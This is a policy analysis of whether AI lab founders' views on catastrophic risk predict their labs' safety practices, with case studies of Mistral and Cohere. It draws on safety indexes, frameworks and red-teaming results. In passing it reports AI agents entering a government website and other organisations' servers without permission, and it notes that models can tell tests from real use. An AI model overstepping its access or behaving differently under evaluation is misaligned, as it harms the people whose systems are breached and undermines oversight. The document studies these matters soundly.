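# Whether AI lab founders' beliefs about catastrophic risk predict their labs' safety practices

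## What the question asks and how safety practice is measured

Founders of advanced AI companies disagree publicly about whether the technology could kill people on a huge scale. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, has said that warnings about extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, has also called the debate about extinction a distraction. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told jurors in a 2026 court case against OpenAI's chief executive that AI "could kill us all". Ilya Sutskever, who also stresses the danger, left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, includes Mensch's and Musk's remarks and supplies much of the evidence on what the labs do.

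Engineers choosing an employer, investors and legislators tend to treat a founder's interviews as evidence about the lab, often because they have little else to go on. A lab may publish almost nothing about how it tests its models while its founder gives interviews every month. Relying on the interviews is sensible only if founders' beliefs predict their labs' conduct. Otherwise, outsiders will give a worried founder's lab trust it has not earned and a dismissive founder's lab no credit for the tests it runs.

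The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Because the finding concerns reassuring messages, it doesn't show whether founders who sound alarmed run more careful labs than founders who dismiss the risk. Answering that question requires comparing both kinds of founder.

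### Belief, risk and practice

Here, "stated belief" means what a founder or chief executive has said publicly about catastrophic AI risk. Their private views may differ, and they have motives to overstate or understate the risk. Mensch, for example, argues that some large companies exaggerate existential fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes or enables mass death or comparable large-scale harm, through misuse or loss of control. Existential risk is the part of this that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An engineered disease that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Founders do not keep the two apart, and neither do the people who ask them for numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Musk has put his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for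 such estimates, at around 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These figures may not be comparable, because "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation to others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that any such estimate is a wild guess. The statements are enough to sort founders roughly into dismissive, mixed and alarmed, but probably not more finely.

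Safety practice is what a lab observably does, as opposed to what it promises. It covers testing, disclosure and safeguards.

The most important test for catastrophic risk is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can help with grave harm, such as making biological weapons, or act dangerously by itself. Testers may set the model fixed problems, have specialists probe it for weaknesses, or run an uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much the model increases people's ability to do harm. In 2025 several companies ran such tests before release and could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. A test that finds no dangerous ability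 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, according to the same review. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Common ones include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, checking customers' identities, and closing accounts used for crime. The companies in the 2025 case released their models anyway, with additional safeguards.

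Disclosure is what the lab lets outsiders see. Since August 2024, for example, Anthropic has published its Claude chat applications' system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. The fullest disclosure is usually the system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports how the company trained and tested it.

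### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a document in which a lab publishes which dangers it tests for, the thresholds at which it will act and what it will then do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic a good framework should follow. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection that it must meet once a model shows that sign. For example, if a model raises the share of novices who can complete a key step in making a pathogen above a set figure, the company's filters might have to block a set share of attempts to get that help. If the company cannot meet the standard, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can, a commitment called a pause pledge.

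Real frameworks are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies hedged their largest commitments, including those on pausing, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores measure only the documents, and the researchers caution that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. A published framework is therefore evidence of disclosure, but someone still has to check whether the company keeps its promises about testing and safeguards.

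Companies wrote many of these documents to meet a pledge they made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists 16 original signatories, including Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They agreed to assess severe risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and say what they would do if those thresholds were reached. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also endorsed a list of current good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting unreleased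 models from theft.

The pledge is voluntary, and companies can change their approach if they explain the change publicly. It also covers only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Labs that trail the leaders, particularly smaller companies, can therefore argue that the pledge covers none of their models.

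The number of signatories had grown to 20 by late 2025, but eight of them had not published the promised framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Cohere and xAI among the companies that published a framework and Mistral and Zhipu among those that did not. The founders of Cohere and xAI hold sharply opposing views on the risk of extinction from AI, so publication alone is a poor guide to what a founder thinks.

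### Open weights

Some labs keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. A lab can monitor a model it hosts for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, but it has no such control over downloaded copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of risk after such a release irreversible and notes that users can remove the built-in safeguards relatively easily. It recommends testing for the worst case before release, including deliberate retraining of the model to do harm. On that reasoning, a lab that publishes weights needs more testing before release than a closed lab with an equally capable model, because it has far fewer safeguards available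 afterward.

Openness ideology is the conviction that releasing weights is itself good for safety, freedom or competition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), by contrast, proposes graded levels of release that explicitly depend on demonstrated safety and context rather than ideology.

### Rival explanations

If founders' beliefs drive safety practice, then among labs in similar positions, those whose founders express more alarm should do more testing and have stronger safeguards. The most informative comparisons will be between labs that share a country, a market and a release policy but have leaders who say different things about risk. Changes within a lab over time are also useful evidence. If a lab drops a safeguard while its founder's warnings stay constant or grow stronger, something other than belief caused the change.

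If a lab's commercial position (its revenue, funding, customers and distance from the leading models) determines its safety practices, then richer labs and those closer to the frontier should have stronger practices, whatever their founders say. Rich labs can afford the specialist staff and outside testers that serious evaluations need. Labs behind the frontier can also justify weaker precautions more easily. Bengio and colleagues explain that some companies define the risk they will accept as marginal risk, the amount that a new model adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. For a model behind the frontier, that amount may be close to nothing. However, more money may not always lead to more caution, since some of the leading companies have made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do.

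If an ideology of openness explains labs' safety practices, labs that publish their model weights should have similar practices and differ from closed labs of similar size, especially in safeguards. Among open-weight labs, founders' views on extinction should make little difference. However, weak safeguards may result from the release method itself rather than from founders' convictions, so this explanation needs evidence that the ideology came before the choice to release weights.

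Finally, if law drives safety practice, practice should change when legal deadlines arrive, and labs under the same rules should converge even if their founders disagree. Stelling and colleagues identify two jurisdictions, the European Union and California, whose rules refer to safety frameworks. If a lab publishes a framework a few weeks before a deadline, that is better evidence of legal pressure than of a change in its founders' beliefs.

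These forecasts overlap. Labs that publish weights often also have less money and weaker models, so poor practice at such a lab fits two explanations equally well. With perhaps a dozen companies to study, no statistical method will separate the causes. Most of the evidence has to come from matched pairs of companies and from changes within a single company.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the fourth, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The Future of Life Institute chose them for their models' capability, their continued investment and their geographic spread. These criteria leave out Cohere and Safe Superintelligence.

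The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company has run. Current Harms (nine) includes safety benchmarks, incidents and military work. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four indicators each, and Information Sharing has ten. Most of the evidence came from public system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports. The Institute also sent every company a survey, and five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

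Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains that suited their expertise. They graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's domain grade is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its six domain grades. Existential Safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much toward the overall grade as Information Sharing, which has ten. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

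The Index's most serious limitation is its reliance on public information. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims about themselves and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. A lab that tested carefully and published nothing would look much like a lab that never tested. Some important safeguards, such as the security that protects model weights from theft, are hardly visible from outside, and the Index does not try to grade them.

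The Future of Life Institute, which runs the grading, campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, so a sceptic like Mensch could reasonably object that it rewards companies for agreeing with it. The grading panel is independent, but it includes David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that advocates AI regulation. These views don't make the evidence wrong, and the Institute publishes its grading sheets, so readers can check whether a company has a framework without accepting anyone's view of how much that should matter.

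A more awkward problem is that comparing founders' beliefs with overall grades is partly circular. One indicator in the Information Sharing domain gives credit if leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk and talk about it often and specifically. Another gives credit for endorsing the Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The overlap is probably small. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, those two would make up a fifth of the domain and a thirtieth of the overall grade, but the reviewers' actual weights are not public. Leaders' stated beliefs may also affect the Existential Safety grade, since the advice to Mistral in that domain includes a criticism of its leadership for downplaying frontier risk.

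The Risk Assessment grades are a cleaner measure because the Institute counts only assessments that companies have carried out, not stated commitments, but the grades still depend on what companies publish. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a separate safety index on 1 December 2026, avoids that dependence by testing the models directly. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A founder's opinions cannot raise this score, but refusals are only one of several safeguards, and the score does not measure whether the company checked for dangerous capabilities before release.

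## Mistral: a founder who dismisses extreme risk

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. He has dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity since at least 2024, and his company came last in the AI Safety Index. But Mensch does worry about some other risks, and Mistral does take some precautions. If his beliefs shape Mistral's practices, those precautions should address the risks he worries about.

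### What Mensch has said

In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, Mensch argued that existential risk was ill defined and that there was little evidence for it. That April, he told the New York Times more bluntly that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" (Hogg, 2025, *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at tasks. Mensch, a self-described strong atheist, said he believed in neither God nor AGI. He still expected AI to be powerful enough to force workers to retrain within about two years. He also asked for light regulation in Europe, which Hogg suggests may explain some of his scepticism.

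In 2025, Mistral's CEO warned a technology summit that people would become lazy and complacent, which he considered a greater danger than rogue machines (Chougule, *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*). By January 2026, his position on AGI had softened a little. In a podcast interview excerpted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he called it a "north star", a direction in which to keep improving systems, but denied that such an abstraction could solve a real company's problems.

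Mensch made his best-known remarks on 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to make biological weapons. Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Mensch as calling such warnings mostly "distraction tactics" and the extreme risks "still science fiction". He said the real near-term risk was AI's massive influence on how people think and vote, and added that the people warning about extreme risks themselves owned the tools that could exert this influence.

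It is unclear how much Mensch meant to dismiss. The word "still" leaves room for the risks to become real later. Le Monde also treats "existential" and "catastrophic" as two labels for scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity. Nothing Mensch said in New Delhi shows whether he would also dismiss as science fiction a smaller catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Most dangerous-capability evaluations concern misuse of that kind, so the ambiguity matters for predicting Mistral's testing.

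Since then he has talked mainly about his rivals' motives. In June he said they used "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September Mistral rejected Anthropic's call for slower development, according to *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, Reuters, 2026). Later that month Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. He was reacting to two events at OpenAI, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). The company had cancelled a model's release the day before because the model fell short of its safety standards, and one of its agents had entered an Australian government website without permission. On 8 October Mensch told the radio station France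 Inter that Mistral was only a few months from catching the American leaders, and again played down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

### The risks he takes seriously

Mensch denies that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, and he has denied that AGI is a meaningful goal. He stresses more ordinary political and business dangers. He fears that a few chat assistants will form an "information oligopoly" and manipulate elections. He also warns companies against depending on closed models because, he argues, the providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this last argument favors Mistral, which sells the alternative.

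One of Mensch's concerns is close to the loss-of-control scenarios he dismisses. He told CNBC that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Someone worried about extinction would see this as an early, small case of a much larger problem, but Mensch seems to see it as an engineering fault that a competent supplier can prevent. That is presumably why he spoke of negligence.

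If Mensch's views drive what his company does, Mistral's safety practices should be fairly strong on hacking, runaway agents and political manipulation, and weak on biological weapons and loss of control. If they are weak on all five, his views about extinction are probably not the main reason.

### Two pledges and no framework

Mistral has made safety promises despite Mensch's scepticism. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the month after his remark about creating God, and later signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In July 2026, well over a year after the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute reported that it had found none from Mistral. It told the company to publish one and to explain who makes safety decisions. Mistral does not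 appear to have done so since.

The company may have technical defences. Its models have generally trailed the best American systems, so it can argue that they fall outside the Seoul pledge. That argument weakens each time Mensch announces that Mistral has almost caught up. The European code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk" under EU law, and Mistral classifies Large 3, its flagship model of December 2025, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". If that classification is right, Mistral could sign the code without having to give regulators a safety framework or serious-incident reports for Large 3. Large 4, which Mensch says used far more computing power, may be harder to classify that way.

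The two defences have little to do with belief and show only that a trailing lab could sign both documents without giving up much. Mistral's signatures are therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. The missing framework is also weaker evidence of contempt for that risk than it first appears.

Mistral is less open about its training data than about its weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such models are, found no information about the data on which Mistral first trains its models. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a description of Large 3 for developers, lists both the training data and the testing data as "Undisclosed". Mistral does publish summaries of training data for some models. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, an evaluation of one such summary, gave it a C for both transparency and usefulness, partly because it did not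 list the websites from which Mistral had collected text. These gaps concern data rather than danger, but they count against the idea that a general commitment to openness governs what Mistral discloses.

### Testing and safeguards for Mistral Large 4

Mistral's safety practice is easiest to see in its newest flagship, Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it said, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model (probe it for weaknesses), using a version with less moderation and greater hacking ability. This design is sensible because anyone can try to remove the model's refusals once the weights are public, and testers who constantly meet refusals learn little about what the model could do without them.

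The timing was less sensible. The testers worked before Mistral released the weights, but the public could already use the preview. Mistral also kept training the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, raised the model's score on one test of coding agents from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers also received the later versions, they examined a weaker model than the one people can now download.

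On 29 October Mistral released Large 4's weights and some results. The consultancy Booz Allen, one of the evaluators Mistral quotes, praised the model for finding flaws in source code at an attractive cost. That is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. Mistral also reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, on average across three public sets of harmful prompts. In the same comparison, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused about 94% and 51%. Mistral made these measurements itself, and they apply to the model before any user has retrained it.

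Mistral advertises these refusals but also sells Large 4 as a model that refuses less. In one independent test, a model has to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral argues that defenders need to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. Events in July support this argument. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help them respond. Those models refused much of the work, as Nolan reports, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. But reproducing a vulnerability is also a step toward exploiting it. Mistral relies on the model to distinguish attack from defence, and once the weights are public, Mistral leaves the final decision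 to whoever runs them.

How much danger this adds depends on what attackers could already download. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber work. Yet on the broader index of cybersecurity skill that Mistral cites, two Chinese open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score 56% and 57% against Large 4's 51%. Mistral could fairly argue that Large 4 gives attackers little they did not already have. An alarmed founder with a mid-ranking model could make the same argument, so it is not evidence of Mensch's beliefs in particular. Outside scrutiny is also continuing, but too late to change the decision to release. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense intends to test the model in depth now that the weights are out.

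For chemical and biological weapons, the evidence is older and less favourable. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) tested two Mistral models that process images as well as text. It found them 40 times as likely as models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells protection against such output, and a ratio can be this large simply because the rival models almost never fail. The ratio also measures how readily the models answer, not whether their answers would help anyone build a weapon. The same tests found the models 60 times as likely to generate material that sexually exploits children, which Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to preventing. Because nobody in the extinction debate disputes that this harm is real, a failure to prevent it is hard to blame on Mensch's opinions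 about superintelligence.

Many of Mistral's other safeguards are tools for its customers. Mensch says that the company gives businesses monitoring systems for their agents. It has also released Shieldstral, an open model that checks content against rules developers write in ordinary language (Le Monde Informatique, *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*). ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, an automated reading of the documentation for Mistral Medium 3.5, interprets it as placing the main responsibility for safety controls on the organisations that deploy the model. That interpretation is partly inference, but it fits the rest of Mistral's approach. These tools may help a careful bank guard its system well, but a malicious user can run the same weights without them.

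### The Index's evidence

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral 0.33 on a scale where an A is 4.0. The table shows Mistral's grade in each domain and the companies that did equally badly.

| Domain | Mistral | Companies with the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |
| Current Harms | F | xAI |
| Safety Frameworks | F | DeepSeek |
| Existential Safety | F | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek |
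| Governance and Accountability | F | Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek |
| Information Sharing | D- | DeepSeek |

At least some reviewers gave Mistral credit in domains where it received an F. Its average of 0.33 over six domains means that it earned about two points in total. The D- in Information Sharing can account for at most one of them, so the reviewers must have given roughly another point across the five failed domains.

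Risk Assessment is the domain most closely related to catastrophic risk. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard the company tried to bring out a model's full abilities, uplift trials, outside testing before release, independent review of the results, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Mistral's F suggests reviewers found very little of this. However, the evidence stops on 3 June 2026, four months before the red-teaming of Large 4, which would presumably have earned Mistral some credit for outside testing.

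Mistral failed the Existential Safety domain, where Mensch's disbelief should do the most damage. The Institute advises Mistral to engage seriously with the subject, because its leaders offer no strategy for controlling or aligning advanced AI. Five other companies also failed the domain, including xAI, even though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned in court about extinction, which Mensch calls science fiction.

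Mistral's letter grades differ from those of DeepSeek, the next company up, only in the Current Harms domain. This domain includes performance on standard safety benchmarks, which the Institute told Mistral to improve. Several of the other indicators cover watermarks on AI-generated content, users' privacy and military work. The Institute names Mistral among the companies actively seeking military partnerships. So everyday harms that have little to do with extinction contribute a good deal to Mistral's last place. Watermarking is even relevant to political manipulation, which Mensch calls the real risk. The Index does not publish separate grades for each indicator, so Mistral may have done better on watermarking than on the rest. But it got an F in the domain, which would be unlikely if it neglected only the risks its founder doesn't believe in.

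Mistral also failed to answer the Institute's 34-question survey, which covered matters that outsiders can rarely see, such as whistleblower protection, external testing before release, internal use of new models, and the size and work of safety teams. This probably lowered its score. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either, so failing to respond doesn't seem to require a founder who dismisses extreme risk.

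Mensch's remarks to CNBC, which were about American rivals and not the grade, suggest how he might defend Mistral. The Index ranks Anthropic and OpenAI highest, yet Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during three tests, and OpenAI's agent entered the Australian site. He could argue that if labs with such incidents get good grades, the grades may reflect paperwork rather than safety. This argument has some merit, but Anthropic described its own cases publicly, and a lab that shared less would have a cleaner public record whatever had happened. Less capable models are also less likely to break into anything by accident. An absence of known incidents at Mistral would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of its precautions.

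### Whether disbelief explains the record

Mistral's record only partly fits the sharper prediction. Its most visible testing was for hacking, a danger Mensch accepts, and there is little sign of work on loss of control, which he does not accept as a danger. Yet Mistral also did badly on everyday harms. Its practice also seems to have changed while his opinions did not. Mistral was preparing or running red-teaming with state authorities in the same weeks that he called the safety debate a cover for negligence and dismissed apocalyptic risk on the radio. Large 4's growing ability to hack, and the security customers Mistral hoped to win with it, explain the red-teaming better than a change in his views does.

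Mistral's small size is an obvious alternative explanation. In March 2025 it had 200 employees, 60 of them researchers, according to Fortune (2025). It trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt computing cluster that Stock called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Uplift trials need volunteers, weapons specialists, and laboratories or realistic substitutes, and a company of that size would have to take the money from training or sales. But lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation, since Mistral announced in September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion. Writing a safety framework also takes only a handful of people.

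Distance from the leading models may matter more than money. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) judges Large 4 to be mid-pack. It scored 41% on the coding test mentioned earlier, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A lab in that position could assume that the leaders will meet any new danger first. Mensch also has reason to fear falling further behind. In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on building advanced models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

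Mistral's business model also limits how much Mensch's beliefs could change its safety practices. In June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask above all for continuity, and that public weights make it "impossible to cut off access". But cutting off access is also how a lab withdraws a dangerous model, and Mistral's customers are paying for models without that safeguard. Even if Mensch became convinced that AI might kill everyone, he could not add the safeguard to Large 4, and adding it to the next model would mean giving up much of the company's pitch. His beliefs could make the most difference to testing, because he could order biological-weapons tests and publish the results before each release.

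Mistral released its first open model in 2023, before any of the interviews described here. Mensch may have chosen open weights because he already thought extreme risks were unreal, or he may find those risks easy to dismiss because taking them seriously would threaten his product, and the company would look the same either way.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has also called the extinction debate a distraction, but Cohere published a safety framework, so a founder's disbelief does not always prevent one. Disbelief might still be enough to explain a missing framework at another lab, since writing one takes little effort and does not interfere with selling open weights.

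## Cohere: a founder who calls the extinction debate a distraction

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, is useful to compare with Mistral because both companies trail the leading American labs, publish model weights and signed the Seoul commitments. The AI Safety Index does not grade Cohere, so most of the evidence comes from the company's own documents, which are a better guide to its intentions than to its actions.

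### What Gomez has said

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and chief executive, is best known for a research paper he co-wrote at 20 on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In June 2023 he told the Financial Times that debating whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space", as Mollman reports in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023). He considered that outcome exceptionally improbable. He said the real risks were fake social media accounts that could sway voters and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

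Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab, was also sceptical. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had just published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hooker told a Toronto panel that she hadn't signed it because it was too short to support a serious discussion, according to *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* (Brownell, 2023).

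In October 2023 Gomez said that long-term risks should be studied but should not lead public policy. He was harsher a month later, after OpenAI had fired and rehired Sam Altman. Two of the directors involved had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has increasingly turned to AI safety. In a letter to staff, Gomez criticised the movement's "self righteousness" and warned that people who think they are uniquely qualified to save humanity tend to accept extreme actions, as Brownell reports in *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* (2023). In the quoted passages, Gomez discusses how believers behave but does not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

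He came closest to denying the risk outright at a Toronto conference in June 2024. He predicted that AI would take "a while" to exceed human abilities across the board. He described the idea that it would improve itself, manipulate people and seize power as a science-fiction narrative, and added, "I just don't think it's true" (Deschamps, in *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*).

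By September 2026 Gomez was arguing mainly about who should control the response to AI risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development and asked the American government to relax antitrust law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez replied with an essay, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, calling the proposed arrangement a cartel. He also wrote "I do not downplay the risks" and agreed that AI needs guardrails. Two days later he told an investment summit that the risks were real but that a few Silicon Valley companies should not dictate the solution, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). He still challenged doomsday predictions at a Montreal conference that same week, as Kervin notes in *AI companies need to show their work* (2026).

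In these statements, Gomez rejects most of existential risk but accepts part of catastrophic risk. In the essay, he warned that AI failures in banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries could disrupt critical infrastructure and national security. He also wrote that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving, and a large enough attack on hospitals or power grids could kill many people. Like Mensch, he has commercial reasons to resist rules written by larger rivals, but those reasons do not require him to admit that the risks are real.

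### What the safety framework covers

Cohere released its framework on 11 February 2025, the final day of the Paris summit that was the deadline for the Seoul signatories. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to the Seoul commitments and wrote that the company was "not focused on speculative risks". The pledge therefore explains the timing better than any change in Gomez's opinions.

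Cohere's framework (2025) divides the dangers from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as cybercrime or the sexual exploitation of children, and harmful output in ordinary use, such as a biased summary of a job applicant's CV. It also covers attacks on the system, including theft of the model and tampering with its training data. Cohere then estimates how likely and how severe several of these harms would be in a business, and rates discrimination in hiring high on both.

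Weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and self-replication appear only in a passage explaining why Cohere takes a different approach. The company argues that research on these dangers is immature. It says that studies of biological risk, for example, looked at access to information but not the other steps needed to cause harm, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere focuses instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

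The criticism of the research was reasonable, but it calls for better experiments. An uplift trial could answer much of it if the comparison group had internet access and the tasks included the practical steps, but Cohere does not commit to running one. Under its framework, Cohere recognizes a danger only after someone has measured it, and it relies on other labs to measure the worst dangers. Cohere does not appear to have revised the framework after those labs' inconclusive biological-weapons tests in 2025. In December 2026, its website still described the February 2025 text as the first version.

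Cohere is clearer than Mistral about who decides whether a product is safe and ready. Gomez, its chief executive, delegates the final judgement to the Chief Scientist, who can therefore block a release. But the Chief Scientist's authority comes from Gomez, and the framework gives no board or outside body the power to overrule them.

Cohere's standard for release is more troubling. Its "bright line" is that a new model must show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. It promises to investigate and fix any regression before deployment, which is the closest it comes to a pause pledge. Under this rule, Cohere would have to fix a model that produced more hate speech than its predecessor, but not one that was far better at helping someone make a pathogen, because Cohere specifies no test for that ability and a gain in ability is not a regression. Even for the harms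 Cohere does test, the rule guarantees only that a model is about as safe as the last one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the document as one of twelve such policies, so that total overstates how many companies have set limits on catastrophic capabilities.

### Malware under two kinds of framework

Cohere's treatment of malicious code shows that a framework's ratings depend on whose risks it measures. Cohere rates the severity of malware as high to very high but its likelihood as low, because businesses typically control how their employees use internal tools. This is sensible for a bank, since an employee who asked its assistant to write ransomware would probably leave a record and lose their job. Cohere considers it more likely that an honest programmer will copy insecure code from the model into the bank's software, so it makes sense for the company to work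 on preventing that.

A framework built on catastrophic thresholds starts with what the model can do for the most dangerous plausible user. Testers might measure whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without an expert's help. If it can, the company must either show that its safeguards keep attackers from using this ability or hold the model back. The bank's rules for its staff are irrelevant because they don't apply to outside attackers.

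The same model could pass Cohere's assessment and fail the threshold test. Cohere acknowledges part of the problem in its framework, noting that its models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. Published weights are even further from the workplace use Cohere had in mind, because anyone can run them without an employer or provider monitoring what they do. Gomez made a similar point in his September essay, writing that capabilities that find vulnerabilities in your code can also find them in someone else's.

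### Testing, disclosure and release terms

Cohere describes a fairly serious security programme. It restricts access to its systems, with tighter limits for unreleased weights, and pays outsiders who report flaws. Before significant releases, an independent company carries out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the model and the software packaged with it. In October 2025 Cohere also committed to model signing, which lets customers check that nobody has altered the files they receive. These measures protect Cohere and its customers from attackers, but they give little evidence of whether a customer or a stranger could use the model to attack somebody else.

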